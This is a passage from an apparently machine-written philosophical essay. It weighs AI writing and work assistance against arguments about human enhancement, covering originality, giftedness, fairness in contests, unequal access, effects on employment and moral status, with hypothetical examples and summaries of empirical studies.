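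Fekete cites an experiment in which Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found this trade-off in fiction. People wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

The two effects are easy to reconcile. Suppose ten students writing about *Hamlet* would each come up with a different argument alone, three of them good and seven weak. Instead, they all ask the same assistant, which suggests the same good argument to each with small variations. The seven students who would have had weak arguments now have better essays, so asking the assistant was reasonable for them. But the teacher reads roughly the same argument ten times, and two of the three good arguments the students would have come up with alone are lost.

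It isn't clear how far the result extends beyond short stories and the models of that time. An assistant is less likely to determine what someone writes about if she already has an argument and asks for objections. Training a model on each student's own writing might also make the ten essays sound less alike, but they could still make the same argument. It may be harder to keep people's language from converging if, as Cuffari and colleagues think, they adopt a model's ways of speaking and then use them with one another.

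Similarity is sometimes good, as when everyone spells a drug's name the same way on prescriptions or gets the correct answer to a sum. Losing variety does more harm in literature, or in a science where nobody yet knows which approach will work. The loss is also hard for any individual to prevent, because a student who rejects the common argument may get a lower mark for a weaker one of her own. A teacher could help by asking students for a first idea before they open the AI assistant.

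A belief can also be authentic without being original. Suppose the assistant persuades a student that its reading of *Hamlet* is right, and she would drop that reading if she found a better one. Like most people's beliefs about *Hamlet*, hers is not original, but it is as authentic as one she got from a lecture.

### Whose verdict counts

A woman whose politics have changed may say she is glad of it, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Fekete, who works for a company that makes technology for measuring brain activity, holds that neither view is enough on its own to judge the change. Besides his example of anxiety, he describes someone who asks for relief from grief and then comes to care less about the relationship she was grieving for. She feels better but can no longer see what she has lost.

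He also compares people judging a radically enhanced life from outside to toddlers judging adulthood. A toddler can see that adults stay up late, but lacks the experience to understand why anyone would want to raise a family or do research. This is a reason to give some weight to the views of people who have made a change. But people who have joined a cult also say that outsiders can't understand. The person's satisfaction can't distinguish growing up from joining a cult, since both may produce it.

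One difference is whether the person can still understand what she used to value. An adult remembers why she loved her toys and can explain why she stopped playing with them. A person who has changed her politics for good reasons can usually state her old position fairly and say what was wrong with it. If she can only say that she no longer sees the appeal, her new opinion may still be correct, but her approval of it is poor evidence that it is.

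Fekete suggests that disagreements between a person's earlier and later judgements should stay open to reconsideration, and that nobody should continue an intervention after the person refuses it. Reconsidering and stopping are both easier with an AI assistant than with an implant, since a user can stop using the assistant for a month and talk to friends who knew her before she started. Her judgement of the assistant's influence will then depend less on that influence, though the break won't return her to her earlier self.

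A feeling of success can mislead people in a similar way. Fekete imagines a device that produces the thrill of understanding a difficult proof without any understanding. Someone who had struggled with the proof for months could reject the thrill as worthless, because she wanted to understand. Conversely, if AI gives her a correct proof that she can't follow, she has the result but neither the understanding nor the achievement. Whether that disappoints her depends on her practical identity. An engineer who needs the theorem for a bridge may not mind, while someone who values herself as a mathematician has not gained what she was working for.

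### Giftedness when the body stays the same

Sandel's deeper objection to enhancement is that it expresses a drive to mastery and a failure to appreciate life as a gift. To see life as a gift, in his sense, is to recognize that our talents are not wholly our own doing, and that not everything in the world is open to whatever use we want to make of it. He thinks losing this sense would damage humility, expand responsibility and weaken solidarity. People who see their talents as luck have a reason to share what those talents earn, but they may feel that they owe nothing to anyone once they believe they made themselves.

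Sandel's objection can apply to AI assistance, even though AI leaves the user's genes and brain chemistry alone, because he doesn't confine it to changes to the body. He thinks genetic enhancement is similar in spirit to "hyperparenting", in which parents push their children through tennis camps, tutoring and test preparation, and he takes the similarity as a reason to criticise hyperparenting, not to defend genetic enhancement. Parents who give a three-year-old an AI tutor and study its daily reports for signs that the child is falling behind would be open to the same criticism, as would parents who did the same with flashcards.

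The objection is weaker for adults. A man who asks an AI assistant to write his wedding speech isn't trying to remake his nature, and he may have accepted too easily that he has no gift for speeches. If something is wrong, it is that he has neglected an ability he could have developed, or that his wife wanted to hear his own words. Sandel wants people to cultivate and display their talents as well as appreciate them, so he could object to the speech, but for showing too little effort rather than too much control.

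AI could even strengthen the sense of giftedness. A language model's skill comes from other people's writing, so a successful user who remembers this has an obvious reason to think her success is not all her own doing. The ghostwriter effect suggests that people may forget it. If they do, they will feel the pride of a self-made person with even less justification. A version of Sandel's worry about solidarity would then arise without any change to anyone's body.

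In *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, Kamm (2006) questions two foundations of Sandel's argument, that a desire for mastery motivates enhancement and that such a desire could make enhancement impermissible. Both doubts carry over to AI. A researcher may use an AI assistant because she wants a cure for malaria, not mastery for its own sake. If her colleague does the same work out of a craving for control, this may be a flaw in him, but it hardly makes it wrong to find the cure. In *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, Kurtulmuş (2018) asks what is worth keeping of Sandel's account after Kamm's objections. A reasonable answer is that giftedness describes an attitude worth having but is much less useful for deciding what to permit.

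Kass shares much of Sandel's unease, but in his New Atlantis essay he points out another gap in Sandel's argument. Nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria, so we can't decide whether to accept, improve or fight something just by calling it a gift. Kass therefore appeals to something more specific, a human nature that is good and worth respecting, including the human life cycle and the ways people learn, love and work.

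The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three features of human nature that bioconservatives want to preserve, and AI assistance affects each differently. Embodiment and membership of the species are safe, since using a chatbot changes neither a person's body nor their species. Vulnerability is partly at stake, because some people think that struggling with our limits gives life much of its value, and an assistant can remove the struggle of writing a difficult letter. Sociality is most at risk, because a lonely person who confides only in an assistant has changed how she relates to other people.

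Critics of these appeals reply that human nature has always changed. People have steadily become less vulnerable to their surroundings, and their moral concern has spread to more of humanity. A habit can also be old or natural without being good. So someone who objects to confiding in an AI assistant needs to say what is valuable about confiding in a friend. She might say that a friend can be hurt, can need help in return and will remember the conversation twenty years later. These are good reasons to want friends, whether or not humans are social by nature.

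## Inequality and fairness

Sandel fears that people who believe they made themselves will feel no duty to share what they earn. What AI users owe to others depends partly on who gains from the technology and who loses. Suppose a university gives one scholarship for the best essay, and a student loses it to a classmate who used an AI assistant. She could have any of four complaints:

- He broke the rules.
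- Only the best essay wins, so his gain is her loss, and if everyone used an assistant they might all end up back where they started.
- He could afford a better assistant than she could.
- People with such help will come to count for more than people without it, as human beings and not just as candidates.

Critics of doping and genetic enhancement have made all four complaints, which require different answers. For example, if the university gave everyone the same assistant, nobody could complain about the price, but there would still be only one scholarship.

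### Breaking the rules of a contest

An athlete who takes a banned drug gains an advantage over rivals who follow the rules, and those rivals may feel they have to cheat too. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't show that the rules should ban the drug in the first place. Sports regularly accept new equipment and training methods. When a faster swimsuit appeared, the International Olympic Committee decided to provide it to every team at the Sydney Olympics. Someone could also hold a "Super Olympics" for athletes who all have the latest enhancements, where taking a drug wouldn't be cheating.

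Supporters of a ban on enhancement in a contest have to say what the contest is for. One view that has influenced anti-doping officials is that sport exists to perfect natural talents through virtuous effort. On this view, drugs spoil the contest by making it hard to distinguish inherited talent from talent that came from a doctor. Critics reply that inherited talent is itself an arbitrary basis for a hierarchy, since nobody earns their genes. That arbitrariness hardly matters in a friendly game, but it matters more when the losers miss out on a career.

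Using an AI assistant in an exam that forbids it is cheating, just as doping is in sport. If the rules allow it, the student who lost the scholarship must object on grounds other than cheating. According to the encyclopedia, an institution facing a new shortcut must either prohibit it or find a way to assess excellence that the shortcut doesn't affect. A university that wants to know what students can do unaided should therefore ban AI and supervise the exam. A course in business writing might do better to let everyone use an assistant and mark the results more strictly.

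Bans on AI are harder to enforce than bans on drugs because a blood test cannot show that a student used an AI assistant. Many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies ignored a ban on AI. If students did the same in a class that awards its top grades by rank, an unenforceable ban could be less fair than no ban, because those who obeyed it would lose top grades to those who did not.

### When only rank counts

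First place in a race is a positional good, which means its value to the winner depends on how much of it others have. If every cyclist took a drug that made them all equally faster, they would finish in the same order and would have risked their health for nothing. Similarly, parents who chose a taller child to give him an advantage over his classmates would be disappointed if all the other parents did the same.

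The usual reply is that most abilities are only partly positional. If a drug helped scientists think more clearly, one of them might find a cure for a disease, which would help even her rivals. AI can also benefit people other than its user. If it makes a report clearer, readers benefit however many other clear reports there are, though a clearer scholarship essay may only take the money from another applicant.

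In a made-up example, Rosa scores 50 points on a writing task and Daniel scores 80, on a scale with no upper limit. In one version, AI adds 30 points to Rosa's score and 10 to Daniel's; in the other, it adds 10 to hers and 30 to his. The last column gives Rosa's chance of beating Daniel on a particular day, assuming each person's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| | Rosa | Daniel | Gap | Higher average | Rosa's chance of winning |
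|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| No AI | 50 | 80 | 30 | Daniel | 2% |
| AI adds 30 and 10 | 80 | 90 | 10 | Daniel | 24% |
| AI adds 10 and 30 | 60 | 110 | 50 | Daniel | 0.02% |

If the writing is useful in itself, both versions are improvements, because each adds 40 points in total and leaves both people better off. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off or dislikes gaps between people will prefer the version that adds 30 points to Rosa's score.

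A single prize of £1,000 is different, because Daniel would win it in all three rows if the two of them always performed exactly at their average. If each also paid £20 for the assistant, they would spend £40 between them without changing who got the prize, much like the cyclists on the drug.

Chance makes the prize more sensitive to AI. Without AI, Rosa has a 2 per cent chance of winning, and her expected winnings are about £17. They rise to about £240 when AI narrows the gap by helping her more than Daniel, and fall to about 20p when it helps Daniel more. When the gap narrows, Daniel's writing still improves by 10 points, but his expected winnings fall by about £223. So AI can make someone better at his work but worse off in a contest, even if everyone has the same assistant.

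Losing his lead does not show that Daniel was treated unfairly. He had no right to have Rosa remain weak, and a contest she has some chance of winning may be better for both of them. His complaint is stronger if the assistant learned from his work, because he would then have helped build the tool that took away his lead.

### The fear of a genetic elite

Critics of genetic enhancement worry more about advantages that accumulate over generations than about single prizes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they fear a division between a privileged "genobility" and an underclass of the "genpoor". In the simplest version, rich parents buy better genes for their children, who then earn more and buy better genes for their own children. Eventually the two groups might have little to do with each other.

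One reply is to share the technology fairly, as the Olympic committee did with the swimming suits. Another is that some inequalities are unfortunate but not unjust. The encyclopedia gives the example of a ski team from an equatorial country that has no artificial snow to train on. That seems reasonable for skiing, since few people's lives depend on it, but not for access to education or a decent job.

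A bolder reply is that enhancement may be morally required to level the playing field, because people inherit such unequal abilities. Cherry and Fan (2026) report that some supporters hold this view in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*. It is a good argument for giving enhancement to those who have the least, but not for selling it to whoever can pay, which could easily add a new inequality to the inherited one.

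The small predicted gains from embryo selection also make a genetic elite unlikely soon. But money is easier to pass on than a genetic advantage, and a family that can always afford the best AI assistant could keep its lead as long as it kept its money. The fear of an entrenched elite therefore also applies to AI if better access makes a large difference and goes to people who already do well.

### Who gains most from AI help

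The early experiments were encouraging. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT to some of the 444 college-educated professionals in an online writing experiment. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and made them faster, and that those who started out weaker gained more.

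A larger study found the same pattern in a real job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, the agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. In a 2024 manuscript of the study, the gain was 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

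Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant had learned the best agents' habits and spread them to everyone else. This helps novices and customers. But if the company awards bonuses by rank, its best agents are in Daniel's position and have a fair claim to a share of the money made by using their example.

Newer results from Alibaba suggest that AI assistance can worsen the work of top performers. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some customer service agents on the company's shopping platform an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Agents with low ratings improved the most, but customers of the top fifth of agents gave lower ratings than before and more often came back with the same problem within three days. These top agents handled several chats at once and spent longer away from each one when they used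 the assistant, so it may have disrupted a routine that already worked well.

All these studies compared people within the same occupation or with similar schooling. To see whether AI narrows wider gaps, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. Each had to read an email from an imaginary boss, work out from several documents what was going wrong in a business, and write a reply that proposed a solution. Without AI, the more educated group did better by 0.548 standard deviations, but when both groups had an AI assistant, the gap was only 0.139.

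Other studies found the opposite. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15 per cent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it.

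In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at a Texas university to spend three days learning how language models work, some with ChatGPT and some with other materials. Skill at using AI predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, but grades and prior knowledge did not. This skill was the ability to ask precise questions and to filter and check the answers. Students without it gained little or did worse. Since students rated their own skill beforehand, the measure may partly reflect confidence. Giving beginners a map of the main concepts made their results less unequal, which suggests that some of the gap is easy to close.

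*Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes an explanation for the conflicting results, which is that AI narrows gaps when it carries expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good for the task, and widens them when users have to decide what to accept. The point about reliability is convincing, but the point about user choice is less so, because the support agents and the participants in Argentina could also ignore or change what their assistants wrote. Choosing badly does little harm when almost every suggestion is good. It harms the Kenyan entrepreneurs much more, because general business advice that suits one shop can ruin another.

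More capable models may narrow some of today's gaps by giving fewer bad answers. But people will also use them for harder tasks, where spotting a mistake again takes skill.

### Access to the assistant

In most of these experiments, everyone in the AI group had the same assistant. Anand and Idan barred students from using a paid version of ChatGPT so that nobody could buy a better one. Giving everyone the same assistant makes sense in an experiment, but it removes one of the main inequalities that critics worry about.

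The results from Argentina suggest how much access to AI could matter. Scores in this table are in standard deviations, with zero set at the average for less educated people working without AI. Cruces and colleagues tested people with and without the assistant, and the rows in which only one group has it combine averages from those two conditions.

| Who has the assistant | Less educated | More educated | Who is ahead |
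|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.55 | More educated, by 0.55 |
| Both groups | 1.24 | 1.38 | More educated, by 0.14 |
| Only the more educated | 0 | 1.38 | More educated, by 1.38 |
| Only the less educated | 1.24 | 0.55 | Less educated, by 0.69 |

The same AI assistant can shrink the gap between people to a quarter of its original size or make it two and a half times as large, depending on who has it. Stimulants cannot do this, because their effects are so small that a student who can't get Adderall isn't missing much. Critics developed the objection about unequal distribution for drugs and genetic enhancements that barely work, and it is much stronger when applied to AI, which has larger effects.

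Erler and Müller expect AI to worsen the "digital divide", both within countries and between them. People may lack an assistant because they can't afford one or because their school or employer doesn't provide it. Assistants may also help some people less than others. An AI health adviser trained on too few patients from an ethnic minority, for example, might give its members worse advice. Erler and Müller add that human advisers can be even more biased, so a flawed assistant may still be better than whatever advice people had before.

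A free version of an AI assistant removes the starkest form of this inequality, but some remains if paying customers get a stronger model. The free version still helps a tenant understand a letter from her landlord, since she isn't competing with anyone. It helps her less in a dispute over her deposit if the landlord's lawyer has the stronger model.

Companies could also keep their strongest models for their own staff. Outsiders could not then buy access, and the company would have an advantage over all its customers and competitors. A company may have good reasons to hold a model back, such as the risk that criminals would misuse it. But if it withholds a model for safety and then uses it to outdo its rivals, it benefits from a restriction it imposed on everybody else. It would be fairer to limit such uses, or to share the benefits without releasing the model.

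Public libraries are a better precedent for fair access than the Olympic committee's suits. They give everyone good access to books without stopping anyone from buying more. A government could similarly pay for a good AI assistant in every school. For contests such as entrance exams, it would also have to ensure that all candidates use the same assistant or none.

### One task and a whole career

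Even with equal access, AI can narrow the gap on a task without narrowing it in people's lives. Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away after the main task and asked participants to explain the cause of the business problem and recall some details. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, so they had learned something. But they were still 0.2 standard deviations behind more educated people who had also used it.

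How much people retained depended on their effort. Those who relied heavily on the assistant produced good replies whether or not they worked hard, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had stayed engaged. The researchers didn't assign people to work hard, so other differences between participants may explain part of this result. The result does fit evidence that students and programmers learned least when they let AI do the work.

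Suppose Rosa and Daniel join the same firm and write routine reports with an AI assistant. Their reports score 80 and 90, close enough that their manager barely notices the difference. Five years later the firm needs someone to run a department where the problems are unfamiliar and the assistant's advice is often wrong. Daniel, who could already write a good report when he joined, has spent those years questioning the assistant's suggestions. Rosa has mostly accepted them, because they were better than what she would have written. The firm promotes Daniel, and the gap in their pay becomes larger than it would have been if Rosa had written her own reports and learned from them.

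Workers may keep some of the gains from an AI assistant after they lose access to it. During software failures at the company that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than before they had it. The gains were largest for those who had followed its suggestions most closely, and it seems to have trained them. Customer support is a favourable case for this kind of learning because the same kinds of problem recur and the assistant shows good answers to them, whereas Rosa's new job would have little in common with her old one.

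Wages could also move in either direction. If novices can do nearly as well as experts, a firm might hire more novices and pay them more. It might also stop paying extra for expertise, or develop the assistant until it no longer needs either group of workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on wages or on whom the company hired, and they warn against drawing conclusions about either from their results.

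### When the system needs no partner

Now suppose the firm doesn't need both Rosa and Daniel, because the AI system can do the work alone and would score 95. In the version where AI narrows the gap, Rosa scores 80 with its help and Daniel 90, so the firm does better without either of them. In the version where AI widens the gap, the firm still has reason to pay Daniel, who scores 110, but not Rosa, who scores 60.

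Novices have reason to worry about the evidence that AI narrows performance gaps between weak and strong users. An assistant helps weak users most when it supplies the skill they lack, but the more of that skill it supplies, the less reason an employer has to hire them.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) searched American payroll records, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, for signs that AI was affecting employment. They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in less exposed occupations it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show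 no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. One possible reason for the declines among young people is that AI is good at what people can learn from books and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate knows. Older workers also know things they picked up on the job and may never have written down.

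The researchers don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Youth employment in more and less exposed occupations sometimes diverged before ChatGPT existed, especially during the pandemic. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation roughly halves the estimated difference between the most and least exposed occupations. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. But it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

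If so, young workers have a complaint about distribution that equal access to AI can't resolve. A free subscription for every graduate wouldn't help those whose work AI can do. People who never get a junior job also lose the training that comes with it, not just the wages. An individual firm has little reason to provide that training, since a rival may hire away anyone it trains. That is a case for sharing the cost, for instance through a levy on firms that pays for apprenticeships.

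### Whether augmented people could count for more

The last of the four complaints is about moral equality. Following the philosopher Allen Buchanan, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes moral standing, which a being has if it matters in its own right, from moral status, which concerns how much it matters compared with others. On a common view, a chicken and a human both have moral standing, but the human has higher status. Most people also assume that all persons have equal status. Some critics fear that radical enhancement could produce "post-persons" with a higher status than ours.

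Buchanan doubts this, because he thinks of personhood as a threshold. On one version of the idea, someone meets the threshold if she can give reasons, respond to other people's reasons and be accountable for what she does. A person who does this brilliantly has the same basic rights as one who does it adequately. But it is hard to explain why there should be a threshold at this level and none above it. Humans also have a motive to accept this view, since it puts them at the top.

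Nicholas Agar thinks that higher status is possible and that creating it would be wrong. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It could be permissible to sacrifice ordinary persons for the sake of post-persons, for example in lethal medical experiments, when it would be wrong to sacrifice them for one another.
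2. So the existence of post-persons would make ordinary persons more vulnerable to being harmed.
3. Beings of lower status usually end up worse off when beings of higher status appear, as rhesus monkeys have because of humans.
4. So ordinary persons would probably get nothing that made up for the harm, and it would be wrong to create post-persons.

Douglas accepts that post-persons might be possible but rejects Agar's conclusion that creating them would be wrong. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in ways that are morally justified, unlike humans, who often mistreat monkeys. If morality required post-persons to compensate us generously, we might not be worse off. Even if we were, the value of post-persons' lives could outweigh the harm. Douglas imagines a god-like observer deciding whether to add humans to a world of other animals. Humans would make the animals' lives worse,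 but it isn't obvious that creating humans would be wrong.

The comparison is less reassuring than Douglas intends. Unlike the animals, who can't object to the observer's decision, ordinary people could object to a programme for creating their superiors, and they would be entitled to a justification they could accept. Douglas also suggests that people who became post-persons would benefit because others could no longer sacrifice them so easily. That is true, but those left behind would complain about exactly this kind of advantage.

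AI assistance doesn't come close to producing such beings. If moral status rose with aided performance, Daniel's would change whenever he gained or lost access to the assistant. Even if the assistant were part of his mind, he would be on the same side of Buchanan's threshold as Rosa, because she can also give reasons and respond to them. The assistant only lets him do so at greater length.

A more realistic danger is that people without AI assistance will be treated as if they mattered less. Suppose a health board hears from two families about its plan to stop funding treatment for patients over 80. One family submits an excellent statement written with an AI assistant. The other sends the patient's daughter, who loses her place and forgets her best argument. The board may reasonably learn more from the statement, but the daughter's father's life is worth as much as the other patient's, and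 the board should ask her questions that bring out what she forgot.
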